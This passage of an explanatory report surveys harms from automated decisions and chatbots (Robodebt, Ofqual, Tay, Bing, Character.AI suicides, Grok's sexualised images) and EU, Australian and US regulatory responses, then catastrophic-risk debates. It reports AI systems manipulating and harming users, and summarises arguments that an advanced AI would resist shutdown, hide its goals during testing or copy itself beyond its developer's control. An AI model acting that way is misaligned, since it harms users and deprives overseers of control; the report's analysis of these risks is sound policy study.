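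England's exam regulator, Ofqual, published its grading method, but this did little to help pupils. After the pandemic closed schools in 2020, Ofqual asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, it mostly set the estimates aside. It predicted a spread of grades from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for the pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned those grades in rank order. An outstanding pupil could therefore miss a top grade because earlier pupils at the school had done poorly.

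On 13 August, 39% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had estimated. Pupils could not appeal against their rank, and could challenge a grade only through their school and on narrow grounds. Four days later, after protests, the government gave pupils the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual had reason to distrust the estimates. Once these determined results, the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. A model could keep the national spread of grades steady, but it contained no evidence of what a particular pupil would have written in the exam. Pupils could also compare their results at once because they all received them on the same morning, an advantage over Robodebt's debtors, who received letters separately and often blamed themselves.

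### Whether these were failures of computing at all

Carney, an early legal critic of Robodebt, thinks it is a stretch to call the scheme automated decision-making, since it mostly removed people from an existing process. On this view, the failure was legal and administrative, and rules for AI would not address its cause. An official working by hand could have made the same averaging error, and the department's lawyers had identified it before the software existed.

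The Dutch case supports the objection more than people usually notice. Leysner's first demand came in 2012, a year before the risk model started, so the model cannot have caused it. The repayment rule would have been just as ruinous if officials had chosen people at random. Officials' own selections also seem to have been more skewed than the model's. In Equinet's figures, the odds ratio in 2014 was 16 for a fraud team that investigated groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, compared with 5.6 for the model's selection of high allowances.

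Automation greatly increased the scale of Robodebt, although better software would not have saved most of the victims. The scheme went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, a roughly fiftyfold increase, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online system calculated and notified debts. An officer would have had to produce evidence, a step the software let the department skip, and by telephoning employers would have discovered many of the false debts before anyone received a bill.

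The objection is most useful as a guide to drafting. A rule should apply to any automated decision, because one limited to AI would miss Robodebt. It must also require the agency to show that its method is lawful and its evidence sufficient, because an inattentive or powerless supervisor will not ensure either.

### The European response

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, whatever the technology. Such decisions are allowed only on the basis of a contract, the person's consent or a law with safeguards. Agencies and companies can try to escape the rule by having an employee approve the computer's result.

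In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final decision to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could also apply to a fraud score that officials routinely follow, but it may not cover a model that only selects files for a genuine investigation.

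In February 2025 the court clarified what people can demand to know about automated decisions, in the case of an Austrian woman who had failed a credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides what to disclose. Such an explanation would have exposed Robodebt's error quickly, because people told "we assumed you earned A$750 in every fortnight" could have seen the mistake.

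Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm it could do. They must also plan for human oversight and explain how people can complain. They must notify a regulator of the results but do not need its approval, and public bodies must enter a summary in an EU database.

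By the standard used here, the Dutch scandal's influence on this article is documented, though the evidence rests on one negotiator's account and other groups also wanted such assessments. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include one. In March 2022, Heikkilä reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green on the European Parliament's negotiating team, was pushing for one and arguing that the bill as it stood would not protect people from a repeat of the Dutch case. The Parliament added the assessment in 2023, and a version remained in the final law.

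The evidence for the rest of the Act is weaker. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's top digital official, told the Parliament that every government should fear a scandal like the Dutch one. But she spoke almost a year after the Commission had proposed to classify benefit systems as high-risk, so her remark shows how the Commission defended its bill but doesn't establish why it wrote it. Van Sparrentak had called for a ban on predicting fraud by profiling, but the Act bans only crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

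Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision about them, but they still depend on national appeal procedures to have the decision changed. Both articles depend on the postponed high-risk rules, so neither is likely to help anyone before December 2027. Even then, they will not cover fixed formulas like Robodebt's, which fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

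The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. Agencies describe what each system does, what data it uses and its legal basis. Journalists and researchers can find a system there before it harms anyone, which SyRI's opponents could barely do. But entries were voluntary at the start, so an agency could leave out a system it wanted to hide. In its report for 2023, the Dutch privacy regulator warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" since the scandal (Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

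### Australia's unfinished reforms

Australia's reforms are explicitly linked to Robodebt because they follow recommendations from the inquiry into it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations. The government accepted 56 of them at least in principle and rejected the one that would have ended the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. That secrecy matters here because the proposal in which officials concealed the averaging was a cabinet document.

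The first repairs were to the appeals system, where a new tribunal opened in October 2024. Its president can refer a systemic problem to ministers and departments, which then have three months to report what they have done. Under the old tribunal, a department could lose the same argument repeatedly without telling anyone. Carney judges that these changes restore a fair route of appeal for individuals but do much less about mass errors, because so few people appeal.

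Later events proved him right. From April 2022, the government's computers cancelled some unemployment payments in ways that did not reflect a change in the law. The tribunal never detected the problem, and the department was slow to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman's August 2025 report on the cancellations is subtitled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*.

The government has not yet carried out the commission's two recommendations on automation itself. One was for a common legal framework with a clear route to review, plain explanations and published rules, and the other was for a body to audit the systems. Officials consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, ministers promised in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* to develop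 a framework, but they gave no date. From 10 December 2026, a privacy law amendment will require organisations to disclose that they use personal data in significant automated decisions, but not to explain how the software works.

Meanwhile, a program began to set the funding for older people's home care. In The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026), the independent MP Kate Chaney wrote that staff assessed each person and entered the answers but could not change the result. Even a successful appeal could only send the case back through the same program. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but Chaney says they cover only "clearly incorrect" results.

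On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney MP introduced a bill to enact the commission's framework, which she announced in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would apply to simple formulas as well as AI. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks beforehand, explain decisions, and let a person override high-risk systems. They would also have to list their systems in a public register. Bills from independent members rarely pass without government support.

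Carney doubts that safeguards before launch will work when a government is in a hurry to save money, as it was in 2015. Chaney's bill would therefore depend heavily on its auditor, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office left its doubts about Robodebt's legality out of its reports in 2017 and 2019. Since 2025 officials have been legally required to assist the office's investigations, but the office already had strong powers during Robodebt and did not use them.

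## Chatbots and image generators that harmed the public

Many people who talk to chatbots feel understood, and some of the harm chatbots cause begins with that feeling. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noticed the effect in the 1960s among people using a program that could not understand them.

### ELIZA and the quarrel over it

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that kept up a typed conversation by rearranging the user's own words. He compared it to a foreigner who catches only "I am" in the sentence "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days. If a user typed "You are very helpful", ELIZA worked as follows:

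1. It looked up each word in a list of keywords and found "you".
2. It swapped the pronoun, which gave "I are very helpful".
3. It matched the result to a template that split off the words after "are".
4. It put those words into a stock phrase and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful".

If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum made it imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. The patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

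Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could continue her conversation with it in private. By his account, she had watched him write the program for months, so she knew what it was. Weizenbaum concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Her request is weak evidence of delusion, since people also want privacy when they write a diary, but it shows that knowing ELIZA was a program did not keep her emotionally detached.

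The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby promoted computer therapy, and the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined rows of booths where people could talk to a computer therapist for a few dollars. Weizenbaum replied in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", even if they can do them. He set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but argued that its intelligence would remain alien in some human matters because a computer does not grow up as a person among other people. Therapy was his main example. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he feared that patients treated by a machine would learn to see themselves as objects, and pointed out that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders.

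John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, called the book "moralistic and incoherent" in a hostile review. He thought a computer therapist would be moral if it cured people. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) answered the point about alien experience by noting that people who can neither see nor hear still come to view the world much as others do. He also objected to Weizenbaum calling such research obscene. Nobody had defined the offence, he argued, so a graduate student could not know how to avoid it, and activists could use the word to stop research they disliked. But he considered work on a computer therapist premature, supported no existing candidate, and assumed that developers would test for benefits and side effects as medicine does. An MIT colleague who admired his review still found "important concerns" behind the book's harsh accusations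 (*Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976)).

McCarthy made the stronger argument about therapy because he named evidence that could settle it. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a randomised trial of a purpose-built therapy chatbot with 210 adults. Its users improved considerably more than those on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the messages and could step in. Companies released the general chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now confide in without such a trial, which neither man had recommended.

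### Tay and the "stochastic parrots" paper

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was supposed to learn how to talk from its conversations with users, and within hours some of them had it posting racist abuse and praise of Hitler. Users could also tell it to repeat their words. Microsoft took Tay down in less than a day, and its head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company was "deeply sorry" for the tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Lee blamed a coordinated attack that the company had failed to foresee, although it had prepared for other kinds of abuse. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, steered away from politics and religion.

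Language models built after Tay learned from billions of web pages before release, which made them more fluent and their faults harder to trace. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and now co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues. The paper warned that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, that text scraped from the web over-represents some people's views and carries their prejudices, and that nobody can properly document a data set of that size. It also argued that readers will find meaning and intent in fluent text even though the model only strings together likely words. It cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police had arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The translation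 read smoothly, so the police could not tell from the text that it was wrong.

Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She replied that she would arrange to leave unless the company explained who had objected and why. In December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that she had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Those were ordinary criticisms that a revision could have addressed, and they do not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn. The conference's reviewers accepted it. Thousands of Google employees and academics signed a protest, and the chief executive apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google fired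 the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company.

The word "parrot" in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" no longer fits current models, because they solve problems whose answers appear nowhere in their training data. The paper's warning about readers still holds, because people can trust a model more than they should whether or not it understands anything.

### Bing and the Italian ban

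In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, based on a model from OpenAI. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, the chatbot wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users received threats. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and lead it to mirror the user's tone. Ten days after the launch, the company limited each conversation to five questions. Roose came to no harm, so the episode was closer to a hazard than to an incident. The limit worked, but Microsoft soon began to relax it because users wanted longer conversations.

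Italy's data-protection authority acted sooner than most regulators. In February 2023 it blocked Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, partly because nothing stopped children from receiving sexual replies. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, had not told people about it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it on 28 April after publicly explaining how it used personal data, letting people object to that use and asking users to confirm their age, though a child could still answer falsely. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company appealed.

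The ChatGPT ban, which critics called an overreaction to a popular tool, lasted only four weeks. It produced changes under a law already in force, while EU lawmakers were still working out how to fit ChatGPT into the AI Act. The authority also identified the risk to children a year before the first of the deaths that led to the best-known lawsuits.

### The deaths of young users

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. Two engineers founded it after leaving Google, which had declined to release a chatbot they had built. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking with one of its characters and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She alleged that the product was designed to make children dependent, that it drew her son into sexual conversations, and that it did not direct him to help when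 he wrote about suicide. The defendants denied responsibility. In January 2026 they agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided what had caused the deaths. Character.AI had by then introduced a separate model for teenagers and, in November 2025, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI four months later. They alleged that ChatGPT began by helping him with homework, became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had evaded its safeguards. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still give dangerous answers. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could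 become less reliable in long conversations, the weakness that Microsoft had described two and a half years earlier. The company then added parental controls, including alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and began to estimate users' ages.

The suits have continued. In one, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints therefore amount to one set of allegations rather than eight independent investigations.

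### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network X. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum, but the figure is a projection from about 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. "Nudification" apps had existed for years but had not reached so many people at once.

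xAI first restricted the tool to paying users, which drew the complaint that it was now charging for abuse. In mid-January it said that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. In June journalists still found explicit images of famous women on the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

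Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in California, France, Ireland and elsewhere opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, began its own on 12 January, but the Online Safety Act mainly covers what users share with each other. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reported that Ofcom could examine how X had handled the spread of Grok's images but could not examine xAI, which made Grok. The same gap affects companion chatbots. Ofcom investigated one, Novi, over age checks for pornography (GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*). Digital Policy Alert recorded that Ofcom narrowed the X case on 14 October 2026 to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open.

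The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X had in effect exempted its own chatbot from the duty. She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

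### Rules for chatbots and synthetic images

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content, has applied since 2 August 2026. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake image, video or recording, must label it. Providers must also mark generated content in a way that software can detect, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act's preamble gives impersonation and deception as the reason for these rules and names no particular failure. Such labels would have helped few of the people described here. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, Character.AI displayed a notice that its characters were invented, and labelling a fake nude does little to help the woman it depicts.

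California went further with Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The operator of a companion chatbot must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that the chatbot is not a person and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they make crisis referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, cited Sewell Setzer's death as a reason for it, and Megan Garcia campaigned with him.

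Some child-safety groups withdrew their support for the bill because they thought late amendments had weakened it too much. They preferred another bill, which would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the products were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the second bill because he feared it would amount to a total ban for teenagers. Two weeks later, Character.AI imposed roughly such a ban on itself, so the idea was at least workable for a company whose whole business is companionship.

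The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill, linked it to the case of Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate used an app to make fake nudes of her. The pictures stayed on Snapchat for months until Cruz's office intervened. The law punishes publishing the images but not making them, and a victim has to find a picture before she can report it. Grok posted its images publicly, so thousands of people would often have seen them before the 48 hours began.

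The EU's ban on nudification, in force since 2 December 2026, applies to the tools themselves. Its clause on real people covers realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexual activity. General-purpose image generators remain legal if they have adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban may not cover one common kind of Grok image, a real woman put into a bikini, because such an image may show no intimate parts.

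Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the ban to Michael McNamara, who led the European Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban, and lawmakers added it after the Grok images appeared. This timing is good evidence that Grok was decisive, but this is still an inference because the preamble does not name any product.

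A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but many of these sites have anonymous owners outside Europe, where fines have had little effect on Clearview. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new provision when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her criticism is fair for Grok but weaker for the small apps, because that Act's duty to assess risks applies only to very large services.

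### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Individual cases cannot show whether chatbots raise the number of suicides. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 per 100,000. If ChatGPT's users resembled the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before. Even a 1% increase in the rate would mean about 720 more deaths a year, but that would be too few to stand out in national statistics. A 1% decrease, perhaps because lonely people had somewhere to turn at night, would be just as hard to detect.

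OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Researchers could compare how users fared with different versions of the software, but only the companies hold the records.

A court must decide the narrower question of whether a faulty product was a substantial cause of one death. The chat logs are unusually good evidence because they record what the user disclosed and how the software replied. They cannot show what would have happened without the software, and a company can usually point to earlier distress, illness or trouble at school. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are not liable, though they make exceptions. Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by testing the product, without waiting for a death.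 An investigator posing as a distressed 14-year-old can find out within an afternoon whether the safeguards work.

### The free-speech objection

Character.AI argued in the Setzer case that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output, or at least the public's right to receive it. Courts had rejected similar lawsuits against a heavy-metal singer and the makers of a role-playing game, partly because artists and publishers could not work if they were liable for every reaction to what they produced. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the output as speech. The parties settled before the court decided the question.

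The objection is strong against a rule about which ideas a chatbot's maker must exclude, since a novel may portray suicide with sympathy and a user may want to discuss it. It is much weaker against age checks, crisis referrals or limits on conversation length, because these apply whatever opinion anyone expresses. Unlike a song, a chatbot can also receive messages showing that a user is 14 and in danger, and reply to them.

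Several US state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real nude pictures without consent, and a convincing fake injures its subject in much the same way. The removal procedure is more open to abuse. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform has two days to judge a complaint and risks a penalty only if it leaves the picture up, so the safe course is to delete whatever anyone reports. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he intended to use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The Act does not let people sue those who knowingly file false notices, as US copyright law does for its similar removal procedure.

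## Catastrophic risk: from a dismissed worry to official policy

Lawmakers wrote most of the rules described so far after software had hurt someone, but they wrote the rules against AI catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or worse, before one had happened. They relied on arguments, expert warnings and laboratory tests. Less than a decade earlier, a White House report had advised that fears of such a catastrophe should barely affect policy.

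### Bostrom's book and the first replies

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom revived the worries of Wiener and Good in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His central argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent. A machine could be far cleverer than any person and still pursue nothing but the making of paperclips.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off or changing its goal, because either would leave the goal unfulfilled.
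3. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, so the goal they give a machine will probably omit something important.
4. A machine much cleverer than people could therefore harm them in pursuit of a badly stated goal, and they might be unable to stop it.
5. Tests might give no warning, because a machine with such a goal would do best to behave well while it was still weak.

Wiener had assumed that people would be too slow to stop a machine. Bostrom's second step adds a reason a machine might resist being stopped. This step is the most open to doubt because it assumes a machine that pursues one goal consistently and plans far ahead, which nobody had built by 2014.

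In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking for research on how to keep AI safe and beneficial. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers. The attached research agenda covered self-driving cars and job losses as well as the loss of control over AI. The letter's wording was mild enough that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed it even though he thought one-sided press coverage was maligning his field.

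Other replies were less polite. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A Washington think tank gave its annual Luddite award to the "alarmists".

### Etzioni's survey and the White House report, 2016

In September 2016 Etzioni tried to settle the matter by asking the fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and his article ran under a headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat.

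The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. Bostrom had never claimed that a breakthrough was near, so predictions of a late arrival did not contradict him. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the worst risks of climate change because these are decades away.

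They were right about the logic, but their evidence was thin. They cited a survey in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. Only 29 answered. More than half of them saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or catastrophic outcome, but people who worry about a subject may be more likely to answer a survey about it. Their historical example was also selective. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction, but Good had made the opposite mistake by expecting AI to advance faster than it did.

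Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that a new White House report had eased this concern somewhat.

That report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2016. It advised that worries about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do much the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, fund long-term research, and watch for signs that AI was advancing faster than expected. This reasoning was sensible while the available remedies were research and monitoring. It does not hold for a rule that stops a company from training a model, since only someone who takes the danger seriously would accept such a rule.

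### The turn in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second letter. Its signatories asked every laboratory to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused. Musk, who had signed, founded his own AI company in March 2023.

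On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, although the AAAI panel they chaired had proposed in 2009 telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

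Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". In November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They accepted no binding duties. But Britain set up an institute to test new models, and the participants commissioned Bengio to lead a scientific review of AI risks, which later drafters relied on heavily.

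No disaster occurred between the dismissals of 2016 and the declaration of 2023. But by 2023, officials and researchers had seen what the new models could do, and people who knew more than any official about these models had said publicly that they were afraid.

### Whether the warnings were a distraction

Timnit Gebru, who had warned about language models before her departure from Google, objected that the people now raising the alarm had invested billions of dollars in the companies building the technology. Critics at Human Rights Watch and elsewhere argued that talk of extinction distracted from biased software, surveillance and exploited workers. Others suspected a commercial motive, because a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises its power, and strict licensing would burden small competitors more than large ones.

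Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered that societies can manage several risks at once. Survey experiments published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich provide some evidence for this. Some of the 10,800 participants read stories about existential risk. Afterwards they worried more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

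The experiments do not fully answer the critics, because politicians' time is more limited than survey respondents' attention. In Europe, the duties meant to prevent catastrophe already apply, while the rules on biased hiring software and benefit decisions are among those postponed. Whatever the reason for the delay, people who lose a job or a benefit because of faulty software have to wait for those rules to take effect.

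The theory that large companies wanted regulation to protect themselves from competition has held up less well. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's first bill on catastrophic risk, which would have applied only to very expensive models and spared most of their smaller rivals. The large companies may still have profited from the publicity.

### Frontier safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies. In the original design a company makes "if-then" commitments. For biological weapons, for example, they work roughly like this:

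1. The company defines a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a weapon.
2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If a model has it, or the company cannot rule it out, the company adds safeguards. These include software that blocks dangerous answers and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need in order to run a copy.
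4. If the company cannot put adequate safeguards in place, it holds the model back.

Anthropic took the third step in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The second step has proved the hardest. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that a novice could make a weapon. A laboratory trial with real people would be better evidence, but it takes so long that more powerful models are released before it ends.

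*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticised the frameworks for concentrating on prevention and neglecting what happens when it fails. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control but could not improve itself, the developer, the cloud companies and the government would all have to act, and they might be discussing how to do so for the first time. Mengesha proposed that they file their plans with a public authority beforehand and forfeit a bond if they fail to carry them out. Nuclear regulators and health agencies already plan in a similar way, agreeing in advance on who must notify whom.

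### The European duties for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act sorted systems by their use. A model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single use, so it did not fit this scheme. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how ChatGPT's popularity surprised lawmakers. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted duties for the underlying models, reasoning that developers should find a flaw before it spreads to every product built on the model. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct that companies would write for themselves. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after a session of about 36 hours.

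The resulting duties, which have applied since August 2025, have two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

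The law presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and exceeds the limit. A model half that size, trained on the same text, does not. The count is easy to check before anyone has used the model, but it is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The Commission can therefore change the threshold, or designate a model that falls below it.

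The lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble, citing "international approaches" that had identified risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second risk is the problem Wiener and Bostrom had described, and the lawmakers cited no accident as evidence of it.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these general duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against that limit and report the results to the AI Office. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it,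 xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Much of the safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. Williams and Freund describe those frameworks in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a foundation for regulation in both Europe and the United States.

### California's veto

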